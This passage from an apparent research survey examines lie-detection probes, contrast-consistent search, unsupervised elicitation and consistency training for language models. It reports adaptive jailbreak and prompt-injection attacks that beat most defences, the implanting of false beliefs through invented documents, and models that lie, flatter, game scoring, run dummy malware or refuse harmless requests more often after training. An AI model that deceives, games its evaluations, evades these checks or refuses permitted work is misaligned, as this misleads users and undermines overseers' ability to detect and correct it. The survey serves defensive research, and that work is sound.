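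Better training data can remove some of these cues. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples that included true answers that broke an instruction and false answers that followed it. On Llama, its AUROC was at least 0.976 in both role-play tests and 1.0 in all three tests of misleading cues, though they had designed its training data with those cues in mind. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the three cue tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

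### Finding out what a model believes

A lie detector's score is only as reliable as the labels that mark some answers as lies. Under the usual rule, which Pacchiardi and colleagues used, an answer counts as a lie only if the model gives the right answer under neutral conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that the Liars' Bench dataset applies a similar rule to models told to deceive.

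The rule is less helpful when training has produced the false answer. Suppose a developer trains a model to say the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But the training may instead have made it believe the sky is green, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex. It would give the same answer in all three cases. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly hiding. When a detector doesn't flag such a model's false answer, the model may not have been lying.

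Researchers can include a lie in these tests only if they already have some way to show that the model is lying, and such lies may be easier to catch than the ones that matter. Cooney and colleagues relied on the written reasoning, then looked for the same belief in unfamiliar situations, such as the translations. An older model organism, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time, which suggests that it had never fully learned the belief.

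Even the labels for factual questions can be wrong. In one part of Liars' Bench, Llama 3.3 70B answers questions about dangerous subjects, and a wrong answer under a harmful framing counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under harmless framings. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model can also make mistakes, but some of the answers labelled as lies were probably correct.

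A model's answers about itself can also be false. Llama 3.3 70B said it had a hidden objective when nobody had trained it to have one. It also falsely confessed to four specific bad behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A confession from Llama is therefore poor evidence that it has such a behaviour.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that presents a suspect with the real detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the real one. The method reads a model's activations for each option of a multiple-choice question to find the one it recognises as correct. When eight models concealed answers they could give, the method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they couldn't answer. The rate also fell to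 about that lower level after training meant to remove the knowledge. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't have it, which a wrong answer alone can't do. However, a model that gives false answers automatically might still recognise the right one, so recognition doesn't prove that it is lying.

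## Tests of contrast-consistent probes inside the model

A model that lies or follows a planted instruction may still compute the true answer internally. If it does, a small classifier that reads the model's activations could recover that answer whatever the output is. The supervised lie-detection probes described earlier are trained on labelled examples, which doesn't help when nobody knows the right answer or when the labels repeat human mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces the labels with the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a question. Whatever represents truth inside the model should therefore take opposite values for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches the activations for a pattern that behaves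 this way.

### How the search works

CCS starts with yes/no questions without their answers. It completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" to form a contrast pair. The model reads both versions, and CCS records the model's activations at the last token as two lists of numbers, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

The versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions, μ⁺, from each x⁺, and the average of all the "No" versions, μ⁻, from each x⁻. A linear probe then turns each result into a number between 0 and 1:

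p = σ(θ · (x − μ) + b)

Here θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two values add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only when at least one of the values is near zero.

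| Pair | p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consistent, with the opposite answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probe's answer to a question is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

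The first and last rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort questions into two groups but can't tell which group is "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better, which requires an answer key. They also describe a method that doesn't need an answer key. If two statements land in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group that statement lands in is the false one. This works only if the model can judge joined statements.

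### Accuracy and the misleading-prompt test

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models from 2019 to 2021. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for ordinary prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the wording of the prompt changed, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of ordinary prompting.

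Choosing the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false" to a probe's outputs inflates the accuracy of any probe, even one that has learned nothing. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found that probes pointing in random directions averaged 63.9% accuracy on their five datasets. CCS averaged 71.1%, closer to the random probes than to the supervised ones, which reached 86.7%.

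The experiment that came closest to manipulating a model put a series of questions with absurd answers before each real question. One answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates the preceding text should then give wrong answers even to questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The prefix clearly lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer.

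| Method on UnifiedQA | Accuracy without the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0% | 73.5% |
| Probe trained on labels | 89.8% | 90.1% |

On the encoder, the probe kept its accuracy while the output got worse, as the method's supporters had hoped. On the decoder, however, CCS lost almost as much accuracy as the output did. Most current language models have no separate encoder, so probing one would require finding a layer that the misleading text hasn't affected. Burns and colleagues suggest that middle layers are less closely tied to the output than late ones.

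It also isn't clear that the prefix made UnifiedQA say things it "knew" to be false. Prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have been confused by strange text. On film reviews, for example, many of its most likely next words became numbers unrelated to whether the review was positive. On the other five models, the prefix changed the accuracy of ordinary prompting by at most about three percentage points in either direction. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were lying, but suggest doing so in future work.

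### Why other features fit the loss equally well

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can be as low for a probe that tracks any other yes/no feature of the questions as for one that tracks truth. For any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a loss of zero, the lowest possible value. If h is 1 when the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, the probe gives "Are cats mammals?" p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, and "Is Paris in France?" p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1. Its answers depend only on whether the question mentions an animal.

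A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to give any chosen list of answers by replacing p with 1 − p in both halves of each pair where its answer differs from the list. For example, a pair with the values 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second term of the original loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because that loss is slightly biased towards low values. Farquhar and colleagues correct the bias by using the distance to the nearer extreme, 0 or 1, which makes the total loss exactly the same before and after the change.

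The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, prompts asking whether film reviews were positive. When they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, CCS did no better than guessing on the reviews. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

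This seems odd because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same extra word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent the combination of the extra word and the answer, so that the answer moves the activations further in one group of prompts than in the other. Suppose the activations along one direction are as follows.

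| Extra word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | After subtracting the averages, 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 | −1 and 1 |
| Shed | 3 | −3 | 1 and −1 |

After the subtraction, the two halves of every pair are exact opposites, as the loss requires, and only the extra word determines which half is positive.

### Alice's opinion and the model's own

Farquhar and colleagues next tested a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. With another model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a similarly clear result.

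In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but never stated her view of the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting points. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models.

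The results about Alice matter more for lie detection than the ones about bananas. A language model learns to predict text by people who disagree, so representing what a sceptic, a party's supporters or a professor would say is useful to it. Each of these sets of opinions is consistent under negation. For example, if Alice thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative. This consistency rule therefore can't single out the model's own belief, for the same reason that a coherent falsehood passes every entailment probe. Adding more rules of logic may not help, because a character's opinions can satisfy those too. If a model is lying, the probe could find the story it is telling the user instead of what it believes.

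Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model contains only a few features that look like truth. They are responding to the argument that, if it did, a researcher could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs.

### Repairs to the method

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distraction before training the probe. They average the two halves of each contrast pair, which cancels the difference between true and false and leaves mainly what the halves share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages, and the normalisation step then works within each group. In the example above, the "Banana" group has averages of 1 and −1, so normalisation turns both of its values into zero and removes the effect of the extra word. The table shows average accuracy on Mistral 7B.

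| Prompts | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Claims that include common misconceptions | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| The same claims, with a careful professor answering | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The repair works well against a distraction that splits the prompts into groups, but it makes no difference in the last two rows. In those rows, CCS gains ten points when the prompt adds a professor and instructions to take each claim literally and research it carefully. The instructions alone add seven points. Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

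Fry and colleagues changed the loss to reward directions along which the two halves of a pair lie far apart and their midpoint is near zero. This raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 75.6%, but they used labels to decide how to weight the two goals. Since several different losses performed about as well as the original, they conclude that the method's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

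Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS did well. With only the consistency term, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. With only the confidence term, it stayed between 81% and 100%. The consistency term, which enforces logic, therefore contributes less than the confidence term, which is meant to prevent a trivial solution. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the probe finds the truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair, but may otherwise find something else.

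Their own method can reveal the problem. For each direction, it multiplies the positions of the two halves of each pair and adds up the products. A strongly negative total means that the halves usually lie on opposite sides. If one direction stands out, the data probably isolate a single feature. In a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. A researcher can therefore use the totals to detect that there are several candidates, but still has to look at examples to see which one is truth.

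### Models trained to answer falsely for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a better test of whether probes can find the correct answer when a model's output is false. They trained 96 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

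The main experiment trained each probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. The researchers report how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's knowledge a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On average the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
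| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| CCS | All questions, including Bob's | 15% | 0.58 |

The first two rows are good evidence that correct answers remain in the activations when the output is wrong. The third row shows a serious problem for CCS, because the method's main attraction is that it can train on questions nobody can answer, yet including them made it much worse. This is possibly because the difference between Alice and Bob then becomes a prominent feature of the data. CCS was also sensitive to varied wording. On Mistral 7B, the gap recovered fell from 67% to about zero when the questions followed many different templates, and rose back to 52% when each one ended with the same standard question.

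CCS had one advantage, which was that when it worked on Alice's questions, it usually worked on Bob's too. Supervised probes on late layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that generalizes as CCS does.

They also tried to detect the false answers without recovering the true ones. They recorded a probe's outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new set of outputs lay from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.90 using CCS and up to 0.95 using supervised probes. The detector did worse on the datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it responds to the change in behaviour and not just to Bob's name. In several datasets the prompt asks what Bob thinks, so those false answers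 are closer to role-play than to lying.

### Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Unsupervised elicitation methods draw accurate answers from a model without labels, and not all of them use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of true/false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. Training on these labels can match training on correct ones when the training set is small. But the method can find only a concept that is already prominent in the model. When researchers asked which of two poems was better and counted poems that mentioned the sun as better, without telling the model, the method did no better than guessing.

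Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, several related probes and some prompting methods on Llama 3.1 under less favourable conditions and found none of them reliable. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when a maths problem came with a professor's randomly chosen opinion. They lost less than five points when the prompt had extra punctuation and less than two when its tense changed. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably reduce the loss caused by the professor's opinion. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched the speaker's politics more closely than the facts.

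Their test on malicious computer commands is closer to the problem an operator would face. The commands came from an AI agent that was either doing a task honestly or trying to download and run dummy malware. An operator's records would be mostly harmless, so the researchers also trained the methods on data that were 99% or 100% safe. With that training data, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because 58% of the safe sequences contained a command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did.

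The methods were also too confident about questions with no correct answer. They gave political opinions scores about as extreme as those for sums. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would rely on these methods where they have no answer key. The study doesn't cover models that deliberately interfere with the probe.

Supervised probes can handle some distractions more directly than CCS, which has no labels to learn from. Besides the examples with broken instructions, von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on negated facts, so it could learn from the labels to ignore the word "not".

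### Using a probe while the model is running

An operator could train a probe in advance and use it to check the model's answers. For example, the spam filter described earlier labels a scam "Not spam" because of an instruction in the message. The operator's system would run the model on the question "Is this message spam?" once with "Yes" added and once with "No", and raise an alarm if the probe scored "Yes" higher. Processing two short completions takes far less compute than generating ten new answers.

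The check needs access to the model's activations, so the developer or someone running an open-weight model can use it, but an ordinary customer of a commercial model can't. It also needs questions with two mutually exclusive answers. A long reply would first have to be split into separate claims, and an action such as sending an email isn't true or false. The operator could ask whether the user had requested the action, but the probe would have to work on that kind of question.

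Setting a threshold would be difficult because the probe's outputs aren't reliable probabilities. On one dataset, Fry and colleagues found that a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more extreme values than a probe on its decoder, but the encoder probe was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

Ordinary errors would also cause many false alarms. Suppose the model's honest answers are right 95% of the time, the probe is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model and the probe will then disagree on 23% of honest answers. If one answer in a thousand is a lie and the probe catches 80% of the lies, only about one alarm in 290 will be for a lie. Some of the other alarms would still be useful, because the model would be wrong and the probe right on about 4% of honest answers.

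A jailbroken output need not be false, so the probe may find no disagreement. The closest work on harmful content is *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025), which applied CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and measured how often the probe accepted or rejected both. If the probe gives "yes" 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one, and gives "no" the remaining 0.15 and 0.12, the contradiction score is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 0.77. This score measures how a model represents the statements, not whether an attacker has manipulated its output.

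None of these studies tested CCS on jailbreaks or prompt injections. In the malicious-command test, the probes used the activations of a Llama model that was judging another agent's commands, not those of the misbehaving agent itself. The spam filter would be a fairer test, because the planted instruction would be in the probed model's own input. Leaving the instruction out of the probe's input would avoid the distraction, but the operator would first have to find it in the message.

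## Tests in which attackers or training remove the disagreement

Most of the attackers in the tests so far prepared their prompts without knowing which check they would face, but a real attacker can watch a prompt fail and write a better one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence should be judged by how it does against the strongest attacker, which a collection of old prompts can't show. They adapted attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. For example, when the defence was to repeat the user's request after the outside text, as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks did.

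Old attacks are also misleading for testing consistency checks because the attackers had no reason to make their prompts survive rewording. They needed each prompt to work on an undefended model, often only once. A test on these prompts therefore measures how stable attacks are when nobody has tried to make them stable.

### What an adaptive attacker has to achieve

If a check flags any disagreement between answers, an attacker needs the same outcome on every query it compares. To get through half the time, an attack has to work on each altered copy with a probability of 84% when there are four copies, 92% when there are eight and 98% when there are 32. Against a majority vote, it only has to work on most of the copies.

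More copies therefore make the attacker's task harder, but each adds less protection than the one before and costs the operator the same. The calculation also assumes that an attack succeeds or fails on each copy independently. If an attack tends to work on all the copies or none, as Pratap and colleagues found with fluent jailbreaks, extra copies add very little protection.

The attacker can also keep trying. An attack that passes the check 10% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in 22 attempts. But most of those attempts will set off an alarm, so an operator may gain more by suspending accounts after a few alarms than by doubling the number of copies. Suspending accounts doesn't help if the attacker can practise privately on an open-weight model.

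Secrecy takes less compute than running extra copies. If the operator draws the alterations at random or keeps the follow-up questions private, the attacker can't tailor a prompt to particular wordings and has to find one that works on most of them. That probably takes more attempts, but the attacker can practise on their own paraphrases. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers succeeded against MELON, which re-runs an agent without the user's request, 76% of the time without knowing the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

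### Adaptive tests of SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack in their original 2023 study. The usual suffix attack can't be tuned directly against SmoothLLM, so they tuned it against a simplified stand-in and tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence. With ten copies of each prompt, these suffixes were no stronger than ones tuned against an undefended model. This is some evidence that machine-tuned suffixes are hard to make stable. But the stand-in may have been a poor guide to the real defence, and the test didn't cover fluent attacks.

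*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026) includes a later test with a fluent attack, in which the researchers aimed the automated rewriting tool PAIR directly at defended models. PAIR's four success rates were 8%, 28%, 40% and 60% against SmoothLLM, and 2% to 22% against the best version of the paper's own smoothing defence. The researchers had a rival method to promote. PAIR is also a general-purpose tool, not designed to defeat smoothing, so a more determined attacker might do better against both defences.

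Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, because the suffix attack uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix while SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 per prompt. However, the attacker may be able to reuse a suffix many times, and the operator must run SmoothLLM on every prompt, including the harmless ones. At 20 queries per prompt, the operator has used more queries than the attacker after 12,800 prompts.

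### False facts that survive questioning

Someone who can train a model can make a false answer stable without writing a clever prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting a false fact, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first is a highly persuasive system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. The second is AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake. The third is training the model on 40,000 invented documents describing a world in which the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

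The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To test whether the model used a fact when answering related questions, the researchers asked, for example, for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model directly, in some tests by telling it that its training had included something false, and in others by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

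| How the researchers implanted the fact | Related questions | Direct challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Answers usually fit the false fact | The model often abandons it |
| Editing the weights | Answers often don't fit it | The model often abandons it |
| Invented documents, plausible fact | Answers usually fit it | The model usually keeps it |
| Invented documents, blatant falsehood | Answers fit it less often | The model sometimes rejects it |

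An entailment probe could therefore expose many edited facts, but exposing a fact from a system prompt may require challenging it. A plausible fact from invented documents usually passes both tests. The documents describe the fact's background and consequences, so the model learns something close to the coherent lie in the Paris example. Some of the trained models argued back in the debate and cited supporting details from the invented world. Extra reasoning made almost no difference in a test on Qwen3-32B, even when the model wrote up to 1,200 tokens before answering.

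The blatant falsehoods left more contradictions. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An operator who compared those two answers would have seen the contradiction without knowing any physics. An operator who knew neither the true fact nor the false one could only look for contradictions like this. It is unclear how often they would find one, because the judge in these tests knew both facts and scored which one each answer fitted.

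Slocum and colleagues also used probes to examine the models' internal activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most facts implanted by prompts or invented documents as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts in a smaller Llama model, identified most of the false ones as false. But when the facts came from invented documents, it missed every false event set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. Even when a probe detects a difference, the model may still believe the fact, because the probe may be responding to the documents' unusual style.

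An operator who only wants correct answers has the same problem with such a model as with a self-consistent error, whether or not the model counts as lying.

### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

Developers can also train for agreement to make a model safer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts, in which the clean prompt is a plain request and the wrapped prompt adds a jailbreak or a misleading hint. If the model already responds well to the clean prompt, its behaviour there can serve as the training target for the wrapped one.

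The output-based version is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It records the model's answer to the clean prompt, then trains the model to write the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations instead. It uses only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, and minimises the average over those tokens and all layers of

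loss = ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the one in the original model. If an activation had only two numbers, (5, 2) for the wrapped prompt and (3, 1) for the clean one, the loss would be 2² + 1² = 5. Training pushes this towards zero, so that by the end of the prompt the model is in nearly the same state as if the wrapper weren't there.

The two versions, BCT and ACT, did about equally well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer. BCT did much better against jailbreaks. Averaged over two collections, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. On one collection, BCT cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

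BCT also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On prompts that merely look harmful, the model answered 75.5% of the time after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. ACT had almost no effect on these refusals. The gap is uncertain because the test used only 191 prompts, and Irpan and colleagues note that some milder BCT settings reduced helpfulness less. Combining the two methods gave about the same results as BCT alone.

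A model trained to ignore hints might also ignore useful information. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) tested this with a different method, based on reinforcement learning. Training raised a small Qwen model's robustness score against wrong expert opinions from 0.375 to 0.508. The model's accuracy when an expert endorsed the correct answer also rose, from 84.7% to 89.3%, so at least in this case it did not simply learn to disregard experts.

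### Five reasoning models under adaptive attack

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, repeated the comparison on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used the same prompt pairs for both methods and adapted a separate attacker to each trained model. The table shows how often that attacker succeeded at least once in up to 40 attempts per harmful request and eight per injection. Without either defence, the rates were 88% to 100%.

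| Model | Jailbreaks, ACT | Jailbreaks, BCT | Injections, ACT | Injections, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1% | 1% | 37% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 30% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14% | 36% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33% | 57% | 96% | 98% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 15% | 50% | 43% |

ACT did better than BCT here, the reverse of the earlier result on jailbreaks. This may be because BCT trains the model to imitate long stretches of reasoning, while ACT acts on about six tokens just before the reasoning begins. This time ACT also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, more than BCT did. In the jailbreak experiments, scores fell by 3 to 8 points with ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 with BCT.

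Testing on a fixed collection of injections can greatly underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. On Qwen3-8B with BCT, only 2.5% of the fixed injections in the same benchmark succeeded. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 18% of the time, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 94% of the time. With ACT, the corresponding figures are 5% and 59%. Shah and colleagues tested single questions with text attached, not agents that use tools.

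*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) changes how the output-based method learns. The model writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.05, their log probabilities differ by 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. This cut the average sycophancy rate across three models from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Adaptive jailbreaks almost never succeeded against models trained this way. The paper gives conflicting average attack success rates for BCT, 13% in the abstract and 5% in the results.

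Which version works also depends on the attack. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models against prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. BCT stopped these attacks completely, but ACT had nothing to learn from, because the planted words come after the prompt and leave its activations unchanged. ACT trained on ordinary jailbreaks can still protect against a similar attack. Shah and colleagues gave an ACT-trained Qwen model compliant reasoning and the first sentence of a harmful answer, and it refused all 82 requests.

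Training against one problem can make another worse. When users keep rejecting its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts to write as if it were distressed. BCT removed this behaviour, but Gautam and colleagues found that BCT also made the model worse at refusing jailbreaks, probably because the model had learned to respond calmly and keep helping.

### When the stable behaviour is the bad one

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where it did, and warned that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 model organisms, each built with one of four faults. The table shows the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs with each of the two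 methods described above.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the way a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad bad behaviour learned from narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading clues in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The changes in the third row and BCT's effect on sycophancy could be due to chance, but sycophancy got worse in 18 of the 20 ACT runs. This is consistent with the earlier finding that both methods reduce sycophancy, because the models in that test usually answered the clean prompts well. The sycophantic organisms often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so training reinforced their sycophancy.

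Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while the attempts to game a score varied widely. If they are right, resampling is least likely to catch the faults that this training strengthens. Deliberate deception might also be stable, but they didn't test it.

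The risk may be smaller for finished chat models. In a comparison on Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no average effect on the versions already trained to follow instructions. A less expected side effect was that the average compliance score on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

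### What is left for a run-time check to detect

If training makes a model treat clean and wrapped prompts alike, some manipulation will fail without any check. But when manipulation does succeed, the same training may leave less disagreement for a run-time check to detect. This second effect is an inference, because none of these studies ran a consistency check on a model before and after such training.

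There is some indirect evidence that training can remove the disagreement. Han and colleagues trained three models to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint, and afterward each did so more than 88% of the time. Removing the hint and asking again would therefore rarely change these models' answers. Irpan and colleagues guess that BCT makes a model's responses to jailbreaks less varied, but they didn't measure this.

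Ordinary training for reasoning may have a similar effect. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that eight of nine reasoning models held to their answers under pressure modestly better than ordinary chat models did. The models' confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57.

If a check catches a smaller share of attacks after training, the whole system isn't necessarily less safe. Suppose 100 attacks work on a model, and a check catches 80 of them because they are unstable. Training then stops 76 of the unstable attacks and four of the stable ones. The check now catches only four of the 20 attacks that still work, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 20%. But 16 attacks now succeed undetected, down from 20 before training.

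The outcome would be worse if training made some attacks stable instead of stopping them. If ten of those 76 unstable attacks now succeeded on every copy, 26 attacks would get past both defences, more than before training. A direct test would have to count undetected successes before and after training, with attackers who adapt to each version of the model.

Training could also make a check more useful. If a model's answers to harmless questions became more consistent too, the check would raise fewer false alarms, and the operator could treat smaller disagreements as suspicious.
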